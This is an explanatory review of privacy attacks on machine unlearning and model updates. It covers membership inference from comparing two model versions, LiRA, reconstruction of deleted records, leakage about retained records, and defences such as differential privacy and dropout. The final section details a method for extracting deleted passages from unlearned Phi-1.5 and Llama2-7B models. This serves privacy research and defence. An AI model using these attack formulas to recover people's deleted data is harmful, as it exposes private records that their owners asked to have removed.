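On a dataset of purchases, SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each handled a small batch of deletions 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On the much harder ImageNet photographs, SISA was 1.36 times as fast and lost nearly 20 points.

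SISA retrains the affected sub-model without the deleted record, and Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to meet their exact definition of unlearning, though Chen and colleagues call it approximate. Like full retraining, it leaves two versions of the model to compare. On Insta-NY, Chen and colleagues' attack did worse against SISA with five shards than against full retraining, and according to the preprint, privacy loss remained large only for logistic regression.

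Backes and his co-authors suspect that averaging the sub-models' outputs in SISA dilutes the record's influence. If one sub-model's posterior moves by 0.15 and the other four don't change, the average moves by 0.03. Dilution may not fully explain the result, because the four unchanged sub-models add no noise, and an attacker who also builds the shadow models with SISA can learn to recognise the smaller change. SISA weakened the attack in this test but doesn't guarantee protection against it.

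### Four defences

Chen and colleagues tested four defences. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC across their four attack models, and a dash means they did not run the test.

| Target model | No defence | Top-1 score | Label only | Temperature scaling | Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 0.916–0.918 | 0.899–0.904 | 0.493–0.506 | – | – | – |
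| Insta-NY, decision tree | 0.928–0.938 | 0.923–0.932 | 0.502–0.506 | – | – | – |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.969–0.976 | 0.946–0.948 | 0.453–0.546 | 0.610–0.654 | 0.506–0.524 | 0.477–0.504 |

Publishing only the highest scores does not stop the attack, even if the owner reveals just one. The attacker spreads the missing probability evenly over the other labels. In the cat example, the top scores of 0.70 and 0.55 become (0.70, 0.15, 0.15) and (0.55, 0.225, 0.225). The distance between these is 0.184, almost the same as the 0.187 between the full posteriors.

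Publishing only the label works much better, because deleting one record rarely changes the predicted label. The cat photograph gets "cat" before and after the deletion, so the difference is zero. But other researchers, including Li and Zhang in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021), had shown how to get around this defense. Chen and colleagues expected their own attack to work again once the attacker had largely recovered the posteriors from the labels, but they left testing this to future work. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Unlearning without Dependence of Posteriors* later presented a label-only attack on unlearning, though a 2024 survey, *Machine Unlearning*, describes it as requiring a lot of computation.

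Temperature scaling divides a network's raw scores by a fixed number before turning them into probabilities, which makes overconfident posteriors less extreme. The attack still reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, so the protection was far from complete. An attacker who knew the divisor could also reverse the scaling, but the authors do not report testing this. The method works only for models that compute probabilities from raw scores in this way, which rules out decision trees.

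To test differential privacy as a defence, the authors trained both the original and unlearned models with random noise in every training step, and the attack fell to about chance. Unlike exact unlearning, differential privacy limits what the two models can reveal together about the deleted record. An unlearned model retrained from scratch doesn't depend on that record, so the limit on the original model also applies to the pair. That limit is loose at ε = 4.64, where one record may make an outcome about 104 times as likely (e^4.64 ≈ 104). The noise hid the deletions far better than the limit required.

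Backes and his co-authors tested differential privacy only on logistic regression, and they warn that it reduces accuracy without saying by how much. Their result therefore doesn't show how much accuracy a large neural network would lose. The preprint tested two defences, releasing only the top scores and releasing just the label, and reported that only the second was effective. The later version added temperature scaling and differential privacy.

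## Later attacks that compare two versions of a model

### Comparing two losses

Chen and colleagues trained an attack model on the outputs of shadow models to interpret each pair of posteriors. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022), Jagielski, Wu and colleagues used only one number per record, the change in its loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the record's correct label. If an update raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.80, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The attacker takes the difference or ratio of the two losses and guesses that the record was in the updating set if the fall is large enough.

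Whether to subtract or divide the two models' losses depends on how the model learns. Suppose the model is a single point, and an update moves it one small step of size η towards a new record. If training minimises the squared distance to the records, the step multiplies the loss on the new record by (1 − 2η)². With η = 0.1, a loss of 4 becomes 2.56 and a loss of 1 becomes 0.64, so the ratio of the new loss to the old one reveals the record. If training minimises the plain distance, the step subtracts η from the loss, so the difference reveals it. Neural networks follow neither rule exactly, and in the experiments the ratio usually worked slightly better.

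Jagielski and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 1,000 images from FMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and updated it with ten more. The best attack using only the updated version was right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, while the best attack using both versions was right 79 percent of the time. The 79 percent figure overstates the attack's accuracy, because it is the best of several variants and the cut-off came from records that included the updating set. With plain losses and a cut-off from one shadow model, accuracy was 72 percent on FMNIST, 68 percent on CIFAR-10 and 58 percent on shopping records.

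A learned attack model seems unnecessary, at least for updates. Jagielski and colleagues adapted Chen and colleagues' attack to their own setting and allowed it up to 30 shadow models. Their own attack, which used one shadow model, always beat it on FMNIST, though sometimes only slightly. They did not run the comparison on deletions, the task for which Chen and colleagues designed the attack. The adapted attack also used sorted posteriors, which don't show which probability belongs to the correct label, so it could not calculate the loss from them.

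Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, an attacker who learns only whether a model labels the record correctly gains nothing from seeing the earlier version as well as the updated one. The result supports releasing only labels as a defence, but the proof doesn't cover attackers who also query altered copies of the record.

### Larger, repeated and unusual updates

Updates-Leak tested updates of up to 100 new records, while Jagielski and colleagues tested up to 8,000. Larger updates protected each record better, but not completely. On FMNIST, the attack's accuracy fell from 79 percent with ten new images to 70 percent with 320, which is almost a third of the original training set.

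The effect of update size depends on how the owner retrains. On CIFAR-10, going from 250 to 8,000 new images lowered the attacker's success by about ten percentage points when the owner trained on the new images alone, but by only two when the owner trained on old and new images together. Leaving out the old data is therefore generally safer for large updates, but not for small ones. The size at which it becomes safer varies, and on the shopping records it was safer at every size tested.

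A series of updates can also reveal when a record was added to the training data, which for a medical dataset might show when a patient fell ill. After eight updates on CIFAR-10, the attack correctly classified 38.1 percent of records as either absent from the training data or added in a particular update, compared with 6.25 percent for random guessing.

An update leaks more about its data when that data is unfamiliar to the model. In one test, a model that distinguished animals from vehicles was updated on new kinds of each. When birds replaced cats and cars replaced aeroplanes, the attack's accuracy rose from 56 to 69 percent as the shift grew. When dogs replaced cats and trucks replaced cars, accuracy fell from 69 to 56 percent, probably because the model already handled these images well and so memorised them less. The images used in the update and those left out came from the same new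 mix, so the attack couldn't succeed just by recognising the new kinds.

### LiRA and confident guesses

A single cut-off for all records ignores that some are easier to classify than others. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts for this. To test a photograph, the attacker trains many shadow models, some with it and some without, and measures each model's confidence on it. The attacker then fits a bell curve to each group and checks which curve makes the target model's confidence more likely. An ordinary photograph of a ship may get 0.95 from both groups, so a score of 0.95 doesn't help the attacker tell whether the target was trained on it. An unusual photograph may get 0.90 from models trained on it and 0.30 from the others, in which case a score of 0.90 is strong evidence that it was in the target's training data.

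Jagielski and colleagues also compared LiRA scores across versions. This usually worked better than comparing plain losses, except on CIFAR-10, where they had too little data to train enough shadow models. The strongest result, 79 percent on FMNIST, probably comes from LiRA, which takes more computation than comparing losses.

LiRA is most useful to an attacker who wants a few confident answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients were in an updating set. One attack finds 80 of them but also flags 20 percent of the other 9,900, so only 80 of the 2,060 patients it flags were in the set. Another finds ten and flags 0.1 percent of the others, so about half of the 20 patients it flags were in the set. The first attack has a much higher average accuracy on a balanced test, but the second does more harm to the people it flags. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of flagged records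 that really were members, or the share of members found at a fixed low rate of false alarms.

By that standard, comparing versions looks more dangerous. When ten new FMNIST images were added and the model was retrained on all the data, one variant of the attack found 24 percent of the new records with 86 percent precision. An attack on the updated version alone had 53 percent precision.

### How much differential privacy leaves exposed

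Jagielski and colleagues also attacked FMNIST models whose owner had trained them with differential privacy. Their best attack had a precision of 0.59 at ε = 0.26 and 0.63 at ε = 1.1. On a balanced test, epsilon limits precision to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

which is about 0.56 at ε = 0.26 and 0.75 at ε = 1.1. The 0.59 is slightly above its limit, probably because of chance in a test with only 400 trials.

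Running the same calculation backwards turns an attack's success into a minimum value for epsilon. When the owner updated on new data alone, these minimum values came within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the theoretical limits, compared with 5 to 10 for earlier attacks on single models. Owners who release several versions therefore can't rely on noise to protect records much better than the theoretical guarantee, even though it did so in Chen and colleagues' test. When the owner retrained on all the data, the audit detected no leak, but Jagielski and colleagues warn that this is not robust evidence of safety.

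### A deleted record recovered whole

Updates-Leak produced blurry reconstructions of new images. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) recovered deleted records almost perfectly from linear regression, a model so simple that ordinary membership inference against it does little better than guessing.

Let X be the table of training records, Y the list of their outcomes, and β⁺ the original model's parameters. Fitting the regression means solving

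Cβ⁺ = XᵀY, where C = XᵀX + λI

The term λI is a standard penalty that keeps the parameters small. Deleting a record with features x and outcome y changes both sides, so the unlearned model's parameters β⁻ satisfy

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = XᵀY − yx

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻)x

The bracket on the right is a single number, the unlearned model's error on the deleted record. Multiplying the change in the parameters by C therefore gives a multiple of the record. The attacker finds that multiple from the regression's constant term, which acts as an extra feature that equals 1 for every record.

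Four invented records with one feature each show the method at work: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 7), with the outcome second. Without a penalty, the best line through all four has slope 2.2 and intercept −0.8. After the owner deletes the last record, the slope is 1 and the intercept 0. The parameters have changed by (1.2, −0.8), and C has the rows (14, 6) and (6, 4), so the product is

(14 × 1.2 − 6 × 0.8, 6 × 1.2 − 4 × 0.8) = (12, 4)

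Dividing by the last entry gives (3, 1), so the deleted feature was 3. The 4 is the new line's error at that point, and the line predicts 3 there, so the deleted outcome was 3 + 4 = 7.

A real attacker does not know C, because it depends on the private data, so Bertran and colleagues estimate it from public records drawn from the same distribution. They also assume that the attacker has the parameters of both versions, far more than black-box access to a neural network provides. For linear regression the difference is small, since anyone who receives exact predictions can solve for the parameters with as many well-chosen queries as there are parameters. Deleting several records together offers better protection, because the attacker then recovers only a weighted sum of them.

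For other models, the change in parameters only approximates the deleted record's gradient, the direction in which that record pulled the parameters. Bertran and colleagues used this approximation to reconstruct images from MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their reconstructions were closer to the deleted images than either the average public image or the public image whose prediction changed most. The attacked models were linear, some of them built on fixed random features, so the results provide little evidence about deep networks trained end to end.

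### The people who stay

Chen and colleagues found that deletion made retained records only slightly easier to recognise. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, examined these records more closely with an attack that classifies each record as deleted, retained or never used in training. The attack uses only the probability the model assigns to the correct label before and after the deletion. This probability should be high both times for a retained record, drop for a deleted one, and tend to be low both times for one never used in training.

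On TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the attack sorted 95.6 percent of records correctly when the owner used SISA, which retrains only part of a model. An adapted version of Chen and colleagues' attack sorted 80.9 percent correctly. But the target model was very poor, and after the deletion it labelled 93.6 percent of retained photographs correctly but only 8.4 percent of new ones. With a gap that wide, checking whether each version gets the label right would already sort most records.

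Fu and colleagues also tested models that overfit less. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 37.5 percent of the time when both versions had low overfitting, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' neural networks leaked little unless they had memorised their training data.

Fu and colleagues tested whether deleting some training records exposes the ones that remain. They ran ML-Leaks, an earlier single-model attack by Salem, Backes and others, separately on the original and retrained models. On CIFAR-10, the attack recognised 80.27 percent of retained records as members of the training set before the deletion and 90.87 percent after retraining. Fu and colleagues also report 92.87 percent for what appears to be the same test. These figures don't count unseen records wrongly labelled as members, so an attack that labelled every record a member would score 100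 percent. The researchers argue that a model trained on fewer records can fit them more closely. In one test, though, the gap between the model's accuracy on retained and unseen records grew only from 24.2 to 26.4 points, which seems small beside a ten-point rise in recognition.

The choice of metric matters here too. Fu and colleagues ran ML-Leaks on both versions of a CIFAR-100 model and combined the predictions. Its F1 score on retained records, which reflects both precision and the share of records found, was 68.5 percent. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it found only 3 percent of the retained records, while Fu and colleagues' own attack found 44 percent.

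Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) had published another attack on retained data five months earlier, in *Dual-View Inference Attack*. Their attacker is a customer who asks for a deletion and can query the model before and after it. The attack measures how much the probability of the correct label changes. This probability tends to change less for retained records, which the model has memorised, than for unseen ones. After the owner deleted 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, the attack distinguished retained records from unseen ones with an accuracy of 0.914 and 0.939 on two types of network. Using only one version of the model gave accuracies of 0.822 to 0.858.

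The CIFAR-10 result may partly reflect uneven training, since one network's accuracy on new images fell from 81 to 67 percent after the deletion, far more than losing a twentieth of the data should cause. The results on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, are better evidence because accuracy barely changed and the attack still scored 0.82, compared with about 0.70 when using only the better single version. The attack may work even without a deletion, because retraining on identical data would also shift predictions more for unseen records than for memorised ones.

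The two teams disagree about what reveals that a record was retained. Fu and colleagues found that the change in probability could not separate retained from unseen records, and that the attacker also needed the probability's overall level. Xue and colleagues relied on the change alone. The difference may be because Fu and colleagues examined a CIFAR-100 model that was wrong about most new images. If both versions give an unseen image almost no probability, that probability changes little, so the image can look retained. But Xue and colleagues also reported accuracies of 0.90 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, and neither team tested its attack against the other's.

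Results on deleting records in batches also seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues' attack on logistic regression weakened when the owner deleted ten records together, but Fu and colleagues' attack got stronger as the deleted share grew from 0.1 to 40 percent. An overfitted network probably loses its memorised confidence on a deleted record however many others are deleted with it. Batching may therefore protect people's records in simple models but do little in networks that memorise.

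Fu and colleagues tested three defences on a small image network after full retraining. Dropout makes memorisation harder by switching off randomly chosen neurons during training, in this case 95 percent of those in one layer. CINIC-10 is a larger image collection with ten classes. All figures are percentages, and an attack that only guessed would score 33 percent.

| Defence | Attack accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Model accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack accuracy, CINIC-10 | Model accuracy, CINIC-10 |
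|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 68.0 | 77.2 | 55.6 |
| Label only | 53.3 | 68.0 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Dropout | 43.9 | 63.2 | 58.4 | 54.9 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6 | 49.8 | 35.1 | 46.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7 | 47.0 | 34.9 | 40.1 |

They consider dropout the best compromise, which is reasonable given the alternatives, but on CINIC-10 the attack still performed far better than guessing. Differential privacy stopped the attack but greatly reduced the models' accuracy. Xue and colleagues found the same with their own attack, which fell to roughly chance while the models lost 33 to 43 points of accuracy.

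### Language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, so two versions can differ in many places. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, searched for the phrases whose probability rose most after an update. They trained a small network on Reddit comments, then retrained it with messages from a Middle East politics newsgroup added. When they searched for phrases starting with "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", which occurred six times in the new messages and never in the Reddit comments. The phrase was not in the top 10,000 results when they searched the updated version alone. They also pointed out that comparing the versions from before and after a deletion request is honoured could expose the deleted text.

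Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested that case on larger models. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7B on a set of texts, then made the unlearned version by fine-tuning the original pre-trained model on the same set with a tenth of the texts removed. The attacker knows the first half of a deleted passage and tries to generate the rest.

The method treats the original model as a blend of the unlearned model and the deleted text. If p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the two versions give to a possible next word, the attacker estimates its probability q in the deleted text as

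log q = log p_after + w (log p_before − log p_after)

With w = 1, this is the original model. A larger w exaggerates whatever the deletion changed. Wu and colleagues used w = 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B.

Suppose a medical note continues with either "cold" or "fracture". The original model gives "cold" a probability of 0.40 and "fracture" 0.30, and the unlearned model gives them 0.40 and 0.05. An attacker using only the original model would choose "cold". With w = 2, each word's score is proportional to p_before²/p_after, which is 0.4 for "cold" and 1.8 for "fracture", so the attacker chooses "fracture". The formula can also give high scores to absurd words that have tiny probabilities in both versions. The attacker therefore considers only words with at least a hundred-thousandth of the probability of the original model's most likely word.

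The table shows the share of deleted passages for which each method exactly reproduced the second half. Here, MUSE consists of BBC news articles, TOFU of invented author biographies, and WMDP of biology papers.

| Data | Model | Unlearned model alone | Original model alone | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.224 |
| MUSE | Llama2-7B | 0.013 | 0.384 | 0.438 |
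| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.005 | 0.070 | 0.120 |
| TOFU | Llama2-7B | 0.010 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.009 | 0.069 | 0.192 |
| WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.006 | 0.050 | 0.075 |

Having the second version helped the attacker most where the original model had memorised a moderate amount. For Llama2-7B on MUSE, the attacker could extract 38 percent of the passages from the original model alone, and the comparison added only about five percentage points. In a test on synthetic patient records, where the attacker started from details such as a name and date of birth, the comparison raised exact recovery from 14 to 21 percent.

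The attacker needs output scores from both versions. Getting them is easy when a developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can keep the old copy. It is harder with a commercial service, even for an attacker who saved earlier scores, because once the guided text differs from what the attacker generated before the deletion, the attacker needs old scores they may never have requested. All the deleted passages came from fine-tuning data, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on text from the much larger pre-training data.

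Adding unrelated text during retraining hardly helped, even when there was ten times as much of it as deleted text. Wu and colleagues also added random noise to the training updates. With enough noise, the attack revealed roughly as much as could be learned from the original model alone, but the retrained model then did little better on the retained texts than it had before fine-tuning.
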